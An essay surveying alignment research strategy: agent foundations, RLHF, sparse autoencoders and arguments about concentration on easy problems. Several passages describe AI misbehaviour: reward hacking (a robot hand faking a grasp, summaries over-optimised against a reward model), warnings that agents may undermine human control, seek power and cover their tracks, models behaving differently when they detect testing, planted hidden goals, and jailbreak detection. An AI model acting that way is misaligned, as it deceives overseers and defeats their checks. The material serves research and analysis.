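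Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm. Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers came second, and tests for deception and similar behaviour third. Yet dangerous-capability evaluations make up 2.4 per cent of safety papers at the conferences. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because companies, non-profit groups and government institutes do much of this testing and publish the results as reports.

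Two areas of agent foundations ranked lower. Decision theory came 53rd, and embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, came 59th. Within interpretability, checking and applying methods came 13th, but feature and circuit analysis, which examines the internal parts of networks in detail, came 60th. The survey therefore does not clearly support either moving the field from interpretability to theory or keeping the present balance.

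The expert ranking is also weak evidence about either. The top-ranked area, forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow, had only three ratings for importance, all of them 5. If one of the three experts had given it a 3, it would have fallen to sixth. Experts disagreed about feature and circuit analysis more than about almost any other area, so its average score hides a split between enthusiasts and sceptics. A two-year test of tractability also counts against slow work, and Perutz's work on haemoglobin would have scored poorly on it for most of the 22 years he spent.

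O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly people who had written key papers in each area and asked them to rate only subjects they knew. People who had given up on an approach, or had never thought it worth learning, were therefore less likely to rate it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports a similar exercise for AI security. Its organisers consulted more than 20 experts in all, held a workshop at which 14 participants scored possible priorities, and then selected the top ones by importance and cost-effectiveness. Panels this small can suggest what to fund next but can't establish how a whole field should divide its time.

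### A large share and a crowd

Whether alignment research is too concentrated on easy problems is a separate dispute, which shares alone cannot settle. The phage group would have scored close to 1 on the measure that gives 0.16 for the conference papers, since nearly all its members studied the same seven viruses, and that concentration helped them. Crowding depends on how much the next researcher would add in one area compared with another, which a count of finished papers doesn't measure.

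The same share can also reflect very different situations. Arb Research divides interpretability into 14 agendas, which include tracing behaviour back to training data, building lie detectors and studying how networks change as they learn. Most of these could fail without harming the rest if they are independent attempts, but if they all rely on one assumption about how networks represent ideas, they could fail together, as the chess programmers could have because they shared an approach. Finding out which is true requires examining what the methods assume and how researchers have tested them.

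## Agent foundations and learning from human feedback: two early bets in alignment

In the mid-2010s alignment was a far smaller field than it is now, and nobody knew what sort of system to study because nobody knew how developers would eventually build very capable AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, decided to study idealised agents mathematically, hoping the results would apply to very capable AI however people built it. Paul Christiano, who had written several papers of this kind, came to think that developers would build it with methods they already had, and that researchers should work on those methods. MIRI's work is now called agent foundations, and Christiano's led to the training that turned language models into chatbots.

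### What would stay hard on an unlimited computer

MIRI chose its problems by asking what researchers would "still be unable to solve, even if the challenge were far simpler". Chess shows why this might be a good question. Minimax would play perfectly on a computer of unlimited speed, so chess programmers had to work out how to play well on slower ones. But a faster computer would not have helped with alignment, because nobody could describe a program, even one too slow to run, that would reliably pursue the goal its designers intended.

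*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, sets out a research agenda in three parts: designing agents that reliably pursue the goals they have, designing agents that tolerate their makers' mistakes, and giving agents the right values. Soares and Fallenstein began with reliable agents because that part offered the most questions researchers could tackle immediately. It covers decision theory, how an agent can model a world that contains the agent itself, how it can trust a smarter successor, and how it should reason about mathematics it hasn't worked out yet. One section is titled "Topics that are Tractable, Uncrowded, and Focused". So even MIRI, which was aiming at the hardest part of alignment, chose its topics partly by how easily it could make progress on them.

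### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner has already worked out every logical consequence of what it knows. Under that assumption, anyone who knows the definition of pi should be certain of its trillionth digit. In practice, someone who hasn't calculated the digit might reasonably give it a 10 per cent chance of being 7. The theory doesn't explain why 10 per cent is reasonable, or how the figure should change as the person thinks for longer. The same problem arises for an AI that must predict what another program will do without time to run it.

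In "Logical Induction" (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI used an imaginary stock market to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so its price acts as a probability. Suppose a statement and its negation each cost 60 cents. A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.20 and will owe exactly $1, and can repeat the trade for as long as the two prices add up to more than $1.

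Suppose that each day a market trades shares that pay $1 if a new digit of pi is 7. The digit is too far along for anyone to calculate in time, and the price is always 30 cents. A trader who sells one share a day takes in 30 cents each time and pays out $1 about one day in ten, for an average gain of 20 cents a day.

A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit forever. More exactly, no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Many sensible habits follow from this one condition:

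- The prices of a statement and its negation come to add up to $1.
- The price of a 7 settles near 10 cents, provided no fast program can find a pattern in the digits.
- If a fast rule generates an endless series of provable statements, the market learns to price them near $1, even if their proofs are too long for anyone to have found yet. Otherwise a trader could get rich by buying them all.

Garrabrant and colleagues also described a program that computes such prices. It adds more trading strategies over time, limits how much each can lose, and searches for prices at which all of them together can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because the rules allow only strategies that respond gradually to price. A trader who buys at low prices and sells at high ones must therefore do neither at some price in between.

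This was a real advance on a problem philosophers had discussed for decades. But the program is far too slow to use, its guarantees hold only in the long run, and they concern an agent's beliefs, not its goals.

Outsiders found it hard to judge what such results were worth. Staff at Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for this kind of research, but their drafts didn't persuade them or capture MIRI's views well. In 2017 the foundation still gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because one highly regarded machine-learning researcher had praised logical induction.

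### MIRI's verdict

MIRI began new lines of research in 2017 and soon made its work confidential by default, in case it helped other people build dangerous AI faster. At the end of 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that this research had largely failed. Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to continue it as their main work. A colleague later reported that the two considered their past alignment research a failure and knew of no new direction promising enough to replace it. The colleague thought the best hope was for hundreds of people to try hundreds of different approaches.

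In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, and its agent foundations team left later that year. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argued for an international halt to developing superintelligent AI. They had concluded that nobody was likely to solve alignment in time, a judgement as much about how little time was left as about how hard the mathematics was.

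A few people still work on agent foundations, including Richard Ngo, who previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. In the discussion of his essay *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), he names Garrabrant, Abram Demski and a researcher known as davidad among those making important progress. In the same discussion, a member of a Prague group that studies agents made up of other agents writes that the group struggled to keep staff and raise money between 2023 and 2025 but is now growing.

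### Prosaic alignment

Christiano, as quoted by Ngo, used "prosaic" for very capable AI whose construction "doesn't reveal any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence". Developers might build it just by training bigger versions of the networks they already had. Some people told Christiano that useful work was impossible until they knew more about what powerful AI would look like. Others, especially at MIRI, thought that nobody could align a system built this way. Christiano thought prosaic AI was likely enough to prepare for, and researchers could start at once because they already had small examples of it.

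The simplest plan was to have people judge a system's behaviour and train it to do what they judged to be good. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) writes that he always expected simple versions of this plan to run into trouble and perhaps fail completely, because people can't easily evaluate the consequences of an AI's actions and a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. But before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to rejected the plan because they thought human judgements cost too much, so he decided to address that objection first.

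### How comparisons become a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. In a video game, the reward is the score, but nobody can write a formula for a good backflip or a helpful answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network called the reward model computes the reward by predicting what people would prefer.

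People first compare pairs of examples, since they find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give consistent marks. The reward model gives each example a score, r, and the trainers assume that a person's choice depends on the difference between the scores:

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If example A scores 2 and example B scores 1, the model predicts a 73 per cent chance that the person will choose A. If people keep choosing B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. After enough comparisons, the model can score examples that nobody has looked at, so a few hundred human judgements can replace millions.

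The system then practises, using the reward model's score as its reward. Since the reward model has only learned from a limited set of comparisons, it makes mistakes, and a system that searches hard for high scores will find them. Trainers of language models therefore usually subtract a penalty when the model strays from its original behaviour:

adjusted score = r(answer) − β ln(new probability of the answer / original probability)

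Suppose β is 0.2 and training has made some answer 100 times as likely as before. The penalty is 0.2 × ln 100, or 0.92, so the change is worthwhile only if the reward model scores that answer at least 0.92 higher than one whose probability has stayed the same. The penalty limits how far the system can exploit a mistake in the reward model, but it limits genuine improvements in the same way.

### From backflips to chatbots

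Christiano and five colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published their first large test of the method in 2017, in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. Simulated robots trained on 700 of these comparisons per task did nearly as well on eight tasks as robots trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. One person taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips in less than an hour, using about 900 comparisons.

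The method's main weakness appeared almost immediately. OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to grasp an object but instead learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping the object.

Christiano had hoped to apply the method to language models by the middle of 2018, but that took about two and a half times as long as he expected. In 2020 Nisan Stiennon, Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI used it to train models to summarise text. As they deliberately optimised harder against the reward model, the predicted score kept rising, but people's opinion of the summaries rose at first and then fell. According to a comment on Ngo's essay, Yudkowsky, a critic of Christiano's broader plan, was pleased that the researchers had realised the method would fail under too much optimisation and had measured how much it could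 take.

InstructGPT followed in 2022. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to users' requests and to rank the model's answers. They first trained GPT-3, an existing language model, to imitate the written answers, and then used the rankings for RLHF. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. DeepMind and Anthropic built similar assistants the same year, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. RLHF had gone from simulated robots to a product that millions of people used in less than six years.

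### Did it help safety or speed up AI?

Ngo argues that this success did more for AI's capabilities than for its safety. Researchers who said that alignment was their motive helped to build the first chatbots at all three companies, and ChatGPT then drew many billions of dollars into AI. They often reasoned that someone else would do the work anyway, but that person would most likely have been another alignment researcher with the same excuse. Christiano and others had presented RLHF as a step towards more ambitious ways of supervising AI, such as having two systems debate in front of a human judge, but Ngo thinks the field never really moved on to these methods.

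Ngo uses "pessimization" to mean people's tendency to produce the opposite of their stated goals. *"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure* replies that ordinary causes explain most such cases, and that studying those causes directly is more useful.

Christiano defended his work on RLHF in a January 2023 post, arguing that researchers can't study the harder failures of a method until someone has built the basic version. He also thought RLHF mattered little commercially, since training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. His "wild guess" was that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

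Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of investment would have. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models already were. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he added that the team behind ChatGPT would have built RLHF or something equally good without him.

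Ngo considers InstructGPT strong evidence against the claim about imitation. He says the 175-billion-parameter model had already learned from good example answers, but in the published comparison that model was the original GPT-3, which had no such training. The small InstructGPT model had learned from both examples and rankings, so the result can't show how much the rankings added. Ngo also accepts that the small model may have learned the tastes of the particular contractors who judged it, which would exaggerate its advantage.

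A remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, is better evidence for Ngo's view. Hassabis had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, and said afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." If the head of a leading laboratory doubted the method, others might have adopted it later without the alignment researchers, though nobody can say how much later.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on supervising AI systems that people can't easily check, asked Ngo for a proper account of the benefits. Marks pointed out that today's models could be far worse, since they mostly don't cause havoc and they reason in text that people can read. Ngo replied that much of this was luck, and that nobody can reliably estimate what would have happened otherwise, least of all people with a reason to prefer one answer. He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world.

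After learning that Yudkowsky had liked the summarisation experiment, Ngo also moved a little towards the view that RLHF was "a reasonable bet at the time" that looks bad only in hindsight. That view seems right for 2017, but the case for it is weaker for 2022, when researchers could see that they were building a product and had less reason to think nobody else would.

### Learning to please the grader

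Christiano is now far more alarmed. In September 2026, he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that developers train AI agents "to get as much reward as they can", which could lead the agents to undermine human control, seek power and cover their tracks. He thought recent incidents had shown that the danger was more than theoretical. He put the risk of humans permanently losing control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years.

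In November he gave three public lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him defining a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and people can no longer stop them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that his one-year estimate had more than doubled since September. He warned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading (Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, covers the lectures).

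The robot hand in front of the camera had the same fault on a small scale. Today's agents get much of their reward from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, so the warning applies to training against any imperfect grader, not only to RLHF. Christiano had expected this kind of failure from the start. Researchers saw it early because they worked on simple systems first, but that work did not give them a solution.

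### The two bets and the earlier cases

Like phage, feedback training let researchers try an idea, see within hours or days whether it worked, and often see how it had failed. MIRI could check its proofs, but a correct proof couldn't show whether MIRI had chosen the right problem, a weakness the comma-less code shared.

MIRI once hoped to make its theory apply by building an AI to fit it, as engineers built equipment to fit Shannon's. That plan stopped being viable when other organisations got ahead with neural networks that nobody designed by hand. Ngo now hopes to use agent foundations to align those networks. He thinks Christiano's framework overlooked this option because it treated understanding intelligence as an alternative to working on prosaic AI. Using agent foundations this way would be a new test of whether the theory transfers, which it has not yet passed.

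RLHF has transferred successfully to several domains, from robots to games, summaries and chatbots, but in all of them people could still judge the results reasonably well. Christiano was originally worried about systems whose work people can't judge, and success on easier tasks is little evidence of whether RLHF would work for those systems.

The two programmes also differed in how outsiders could check them. MIRI kept much of its later research confidential, and its main funder relied heavily on one expert's opinion. With RLHF, any laboratory could measure how often people preferred one model to another. But people also prefer models that are more capable. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study, found that scores on about half the safety benchmarks it tested, including those for human preferences, rose closely with general capability. These tests share a weakness with chess ratings, because a better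 score may mean only that the model is more capable.

Trying both approaches made sense in 2016, when the field had so few people and so much uncertainty. Once companies had a commercial reason to pay for feedback training, an additional alignment researcher working on it made less difference. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory and founded the Alignment Research Center to pursue it.

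## Sparse autoencoders: how a method became popular and was tested

Interpretability is the largest subfield of safety papers at the main conferences. There is less commercial demand for it than for feedback training, so its direction depends more on what researchers find promising, which makes it a good case for checking whether alignment research follows fashion. From late 2023, many interpretability researchers took up one method, the sparse autoencoder. By March 2025, a leading team that had helped spread the method had compared it with much simpler ones, found that it performed worse, and made it a lower priority.

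### More concepts than neurons

Researchers can record how strongly each neuron in a language model responds to a sentence. These numbers, called activations, are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) discusses a possible cause called superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a particular mixture of activity across several neurons.

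Suppose a layer has only two neurons. Korean text could produce the activations (1, 0), citations could produce (0, 1), and web requests could produce (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron then responds to both Korean text and web requests, but each concept still has its own direction.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The entries on the list are its features. An encoder gives each feature a strength, which is usually zero, and a decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

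loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

Here x is the original set of activations, x̂ is the rebuilt version, zᵢ is the strength of the i-th feature, and λ sets the penalty for using features.

Suppose the two neurons have activations (1.2, 1.6) and the list already contains the three directions above. The autoencoder could rebuild these activations exactly by using Korean text at strength 1.2 and citations at 1.6, or by using web requests alone at strength 2. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28 for the first answer and 0.1 × 2 = 0.20 for the second, so training favours the second. Training would also reduce the strength from 2 to 1.95, because this lowers the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. Some newer designs avoid this distortion by penalising the number of active features instead of their total strength.

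A real autoencoder isn't given the directions in advance, and a low loss doesn't guarantee that it has found the ones the model uses. The penalty can even cause mistakes. It is lower when a single "dog" feature also carries the meaning "animal" than when both features are active, so the "animal" feature may stay inactive when the text is about dogs. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, list this fault, known as absorption, among several that make it unsafe to conclude from an inactive feature that its concept is absent.

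### From 512 neurons to a commercial model

In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a single-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They split 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, according to Anthropic's summary of the work. Huben and colleagues released similar results at about the same time.

It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. Eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic was selling. They trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features and found some that responded to the same concept in several languages and in pictures. They could also change the model's behaviour by turning a feature up. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge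 turned up so far that it kept mentioning the bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* welcomed these results but warned against naming features after the texts that activate them most strongly, because when the bridge feature was active, the text usually had nothing to do with the bridge.

It soon became easy for researchers to start working on the method. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large free set of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, and the website Neuronpedia let anyone browse the features with labels written by a language model. Researchers could score a new design by how accurately it rebuilt activations with a given number of features. Arb Research's review counted 44 outputs on the method in the year to November 2025, more than for any other interpretability agenda.

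Comparisons with older methods were much rarer. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025) calls sparse autoencoders "the hot topic" of the previous year and a half, and complains that few people had rigorously compared them with standard alternatives. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recall that their team at DeepMind spent much of 2024 on the method. The team solved some basic problems and improved the accuracy scores, but in the first six months after the 2023 paper it learned little about whether the method would make models easier to understand. Nobody knew how small an autoencoder's error had to be for it to be useful.

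### Tests against simpler methods

The simplest rival is a direction calculated from labelled examples. To find a direction for baseball, a researcher can use the difference in means, which is the average of the activations on texts about baseball minus the average on other texts. A linear probe is similar, but it learns the weights, one for each neuron, that best separate the two groups. Neither method needs a second network with thousands or millions of features.

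In January 2025, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods on 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma models. The first task was to detect texts containing the concept. The score was the chance that a method ranked a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The second task was steering, or making the model include the concept in its answers. Another language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was a type of average that is close to zero if any of the three grades is.

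| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The concepts came from the labels of Gemma Scope's own features. A wrong label hurt only the autoencoder, because the rival methods learned from examples written to match the label. When Wu and colleagues used the same examples to choose the autoencoder's feature for each concept, its detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of its failure at detection came from poor labelling. Choosing features this way didn't improve steering, and even the improved detector only matched a method that counts words.

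The following month, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* whether the method would help someone who already had the usual tools. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task they tried five standard methods, picked whichever did best on one set of examples, and measured it on a fresh set. Then they repeated this with autoencoder features as an extra option. The autoencoder option was picked in 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

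They had expected features to help most under difficult conditions, because a feature that already stood for a concept should need less data. So they cut the number of training examples to as few as two, made one answer much rarer than the other, flipped the labels of up to half the examples, and tested some probes on altered texts, such as translations. Features gave no overall advantage in any of these conditions. The group had been more hopeful in an earlier post, and *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* calls the new results "substantially more negative".

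DeepMind's team published its own test in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful requests, including those that used a jailbreak, which is text meant to get round a model's refusals. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, which included jailbreaks absent from the training set. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The team predicted that a probe using only a few features would work better on the new prompts because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

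The prediction was wrong. An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts. No single feature fit even the training data, and about 20 features together fit it but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations also scored about 0.05 lower on the new prompts, so the autoencoder had apparently discarded some relevant information.

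The autoencoder did help the team find a flaw in its data. A feature for question marks separated the two groups of prompts suspiciously well, and the team realised that only the harmless group contained questions. The linear probe also benefited from correcting this flaw, which made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoder. Smith and colleagues kept autoencoders as one tool among several but gave basic research on them lower priority. They speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in the method.

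The three tests were not fully independent. All of them used Gemma Scope, and Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan of DeepMind worked on two of them. But Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced their main results on a different company's model with a different set of autoencoders, and Nanda and Rajamanoharan had helped build Gemma Scope, so they had good reason to want it to do well.

### Looking for something nobody has named

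In each of these tests, the researchers knew which concept they wanted and had labelled examples of it. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues, argues that sparse autoencoders may be poor at acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. Computing a difference in means requires examples labelled for a concept, so the method can't be used to discover a concept that nobody has thought of.

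Researchers supervised by Nanda's team made a discovery of this kind while studying why models invent facts. They came across features that seemed to be active only for people and things the model had information about. By changing these features, they could make the model invent an answer where it would otherwise have replied that it didn't know, or reply that it didn't know something simple.

In an auditing exercise at Anthropic, Sam Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers to find it. Autoencoders helped the researchers find it, but Nanda and colleagues point out that their data set included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. Circuit tracing, also from Anthropic, uses a relative of the autoencoder called a transcoder, which imitates what one part of a network does to its input.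 Researchers link the transcoder's features into a diagram of how the model reached an answer, and have found signs that models sometimes plan ahead.

Discovery is harder to score than detection because nobody has a list of everything there was to find, and a published example may be the best of many attempts. An exercise with a planted goal avoids this problem because whoever planted the goal knows the answer. Simple methods can also lead to unexpected discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues found faults in data sets by reading the texts that a linear probe responded to most strongly.

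Steering results have also improved. In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen chose features by matching them to the tags that users put on posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. On AxBench's scale, some sets of these features did about as well as LoRA, a way of retraining a model that takes relatively little compute, though still worse than prompting. Prompting scores rose too, possibly because a tag like "baseball" is easier to follow than many of the original labels, so better features can't explain the whole gain. In a test of controlling which language a model answers in, Lamsiyah and colleagues report a score of 84.5 for the difference in means and 42.3 for a version that works through an autoencoder. The two methods used different layers of the model, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.

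### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Drawing on this episode, Nanda and colleagues proposed in December 2025 that researchers start from a goal that matters for safety and then find a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that would show progress towards that goal. They also recommended that researchers first try the methods that take the least effort, and usually stop work on an idea after a few weeks if they can't find a task that confirms it.

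Nanda and colleagues' main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour in existing tests had fallen to zero, but it had also become much better at noticing that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers calculated a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations. The model then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on autoencoders. Nanda and colleagues thought it unlikely that subtracting the direction had itself caused the misbehaviour.

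A proxy task can mislead researchers, just as accuracy at rebuilding activations can. A lie detector that detects only the explicit thought "I should lie now" might score perfectly on a test and miss real deception. Nanda and colleagues therefore want researchers to keep checking their tasks against the goal. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) makes a different objection, that competition with simple methods favours the methods that win the comparison, which may not be the ones that produce understanding. Richard Ngo commented that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be good for.

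*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal essay by an OpenAI researcher, defends the older aim of fully understanding how networks work. It argues that safety researchers without that understanding are like programmers who change settings until a fault goes away, with no idea when it will return. It adds that knowledge of why a method works is more likely to apply to future systems that differ from today's.

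The essay measures progress by the size of the circuit needed to explain a simple behaviour. In 2022 researchers explained one such behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, parts of the network that move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. OpenAI's researchers can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But they do this in small models that they train from scratch with very few connections, so nobody yet knows whether the approach will work on the models people use. Every method still scores zero on the field's strictest tests.

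The two sides partly agree. Nanda and colleagues want some people to continue ambitious work, and the OpenAI essay also calls for measurable feedback. They disagree about whether a better explanation counts as progress before anyone has used it. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 people work full-time in the pragmatic style. Nanda and colleagues say they find it hard to tell whether ambitious work is overcrowded.

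### Where the method stands in late 2026

Research on sparse autoencoders has continued. DeepMind released a second version of Gemma Scope in the same month as the pragmatic proposal, and Lamsiyah and colleagues surveyed 138 studies in October 2026. Much of the recent work tests whether the features are real. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. Lamsiyah and colleagues also cite experiments in which autoencoders trained on networks with random weights got similar interpretability scores to autoencoders trained on real networks.

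Retraining an autoencoder on the same data can also produce different features, as Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found in work that Jørgensen and Hansen cite. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), cutting the training data to a hundredth lowered one design's interpretability score only from 0.683 to 0.659, but the paper warns that similar behaviour doesn't guarantee the same features. An autoencoder can still give a researcher useful hints, but its features are not a definitive list of the model's concepts.

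### Crowding, then correction

Sparse autoencoders were initially a sound choice of problem because nobody knew in 2023 whether they would find anything in a large model, and success would have helped with most other problems in interpretability. Anthropic answered that question within eight months.

Many more researchers began working on sparse autoencoders afterwards, in 2024. They competed to reconstruct activations more accurately, and they could publish each improvement whether or not it made the features more useful. DeepMind's eventual test needed linear probes, which were already a standard tool, about 9,000 prompts and a free model. A few people could have run a similar test months earlier, before the field became so crowded. In mid-2024, one more person working on such a test would probably have contributed more than one more person working on a new autoencoder design.

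Even so, the correction was quick. DeepMind changed its priorities 17 months after Anthropic's first paper, whereas computer chess continued to reward faster search for decades. Some of the people who reported the negative results had built the most widely used autoencoders. The rest of the field changed direction more slowly, though the count of 44 outputs makes the delay look longer than it was, because papers take months to finish and the count doesn't separate new designs from critical tests.

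Dropping the method entirely because one respected team lost interest would also be following fashion. Researchers have tested the claim that sparse autoencoders are good for discovery far less than the claims that failed. They could test it by planting hidden goals in many models and giving autoencoders to only half of the teams that look for those goals.

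## Is alignment research too concentrated on easy problems?

Fewer researchers worked on sparse autoencoders once a few people had run the right tests. John Wentworth believes that the whole alignment field has a similar fault and is much less likely to correct it. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 post, he argued that most alignment researchers are searching under the streetlight, choosing problems because they are easy even when solving them would do little to help people survive very capable AI.

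### Alice, Bob and Carol

Wentworth's argument has four premises:

- Most alignment researchers work on easy problems, and solving these would remove no likely obstacle to humanity's survival.
- Funders and training programmes keep the people who produce something tangible, which is easier to do on an easy problem.
- Newcomers turn away from a hard problem when they can't see how to start on it.
- AI companies favour the views of alignment that allow them to go on building more capable systems.

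He illustrates the second premise with two newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check. For example, a thief might tape a photograph of a diamond over the camera of a system that guards it. The system may detect that the diamond is gone, but if its trainers always judged its reports by the camera, it has learned to report what the camera shows. Bob works on debate, in which two systems argue in front of a human judge. After a few months, Alice correctly concludes that she is making no progress and moves into policy work. Bob has some small results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him.

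This kind of selection can act quickly. Suppose 100 newcomers split equally between a hard problem and an easy one. After six months, 10 per cent of the hard-problem group and 80 per cent of the easy-problem group have results, and only they get another grant. That leaves 5 on the hard problem and 40 on the easy one. After another round at the same rates, 32 remain on the easy problem and most likely nobody on the hard one.

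The result is the same whichever problem matters more. Wentworth acknowledges that under his model the easy problems could be the right ones to work on. Selection can explain why a field concentrates on easy problems, but this is a mistake only if the first premise is true.

Carol, Wentworth's third newcomer, is still learning about Alice's problem when she realises that a tampered sensor can hide every sign of a fault, so nobody can fix the fault by trial and error. She briefly wonders whether a method could work without accurate sensors, but she can't see where to begin and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she justifies this, for example by saying that near-term AI systems will solve the hard part. Wentworth sees little point in arguing with her, because she will only find another justification.

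For the companies, Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build very capable AI and also needs a safety strategy. One adviser thinks alignment is too hard for anyone to race safely. The other's view can loosely be read as permitting a race, and the company adopts a version of that view. Wentworth calls the advisers Eliezer and Paul, an obvious reference to Yudkowsky and Christiano.

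### Recruiting physicists

Wentworth has met people who do make progress on the hard problems, especially physicists, who in his experience tend to see how to approach a problem as soon as they understand why it is difficult. He blames the field's recruiting, which relies heavily on university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The clubs attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, whereas he thinks the work needs roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, though not the credentials (he has only an undergraduate degree himself). He would also keep the new recruits mostly apart from the existing field, at meetings such as ILIAD, a theory conference, where people care about progress on the core problems.

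Physicists have a mixed record in young fields. Delbrück helped to found molecular biology, but Gamow proposed a solution to the genetic code soon after reading about the double helix, and it was wrong. Finding a promising approach quickly is a sign of talent, but only weak evidence that the approach will work. Gamow's RNA Tie Club was the kind of separate community Wentworth recommends, and for years its members admired one another's elegant but mistaken ideas. The phage group also kept to itself, but its members tested their ideas with daily experiments, counting plaques every morning.

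Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about a decade on these problems, published advice in November 2025 for people who want to work on them. He warns that the most important problems are hard to explain, so people who work on them will find less money and fewer mentors and collaborators. He suggests doing some more conventional work alongside and always keeping the option to leave. He would rather people openly decide that the sacrifices are too great than take a related job and persuade themselves that it addresses the core problems.

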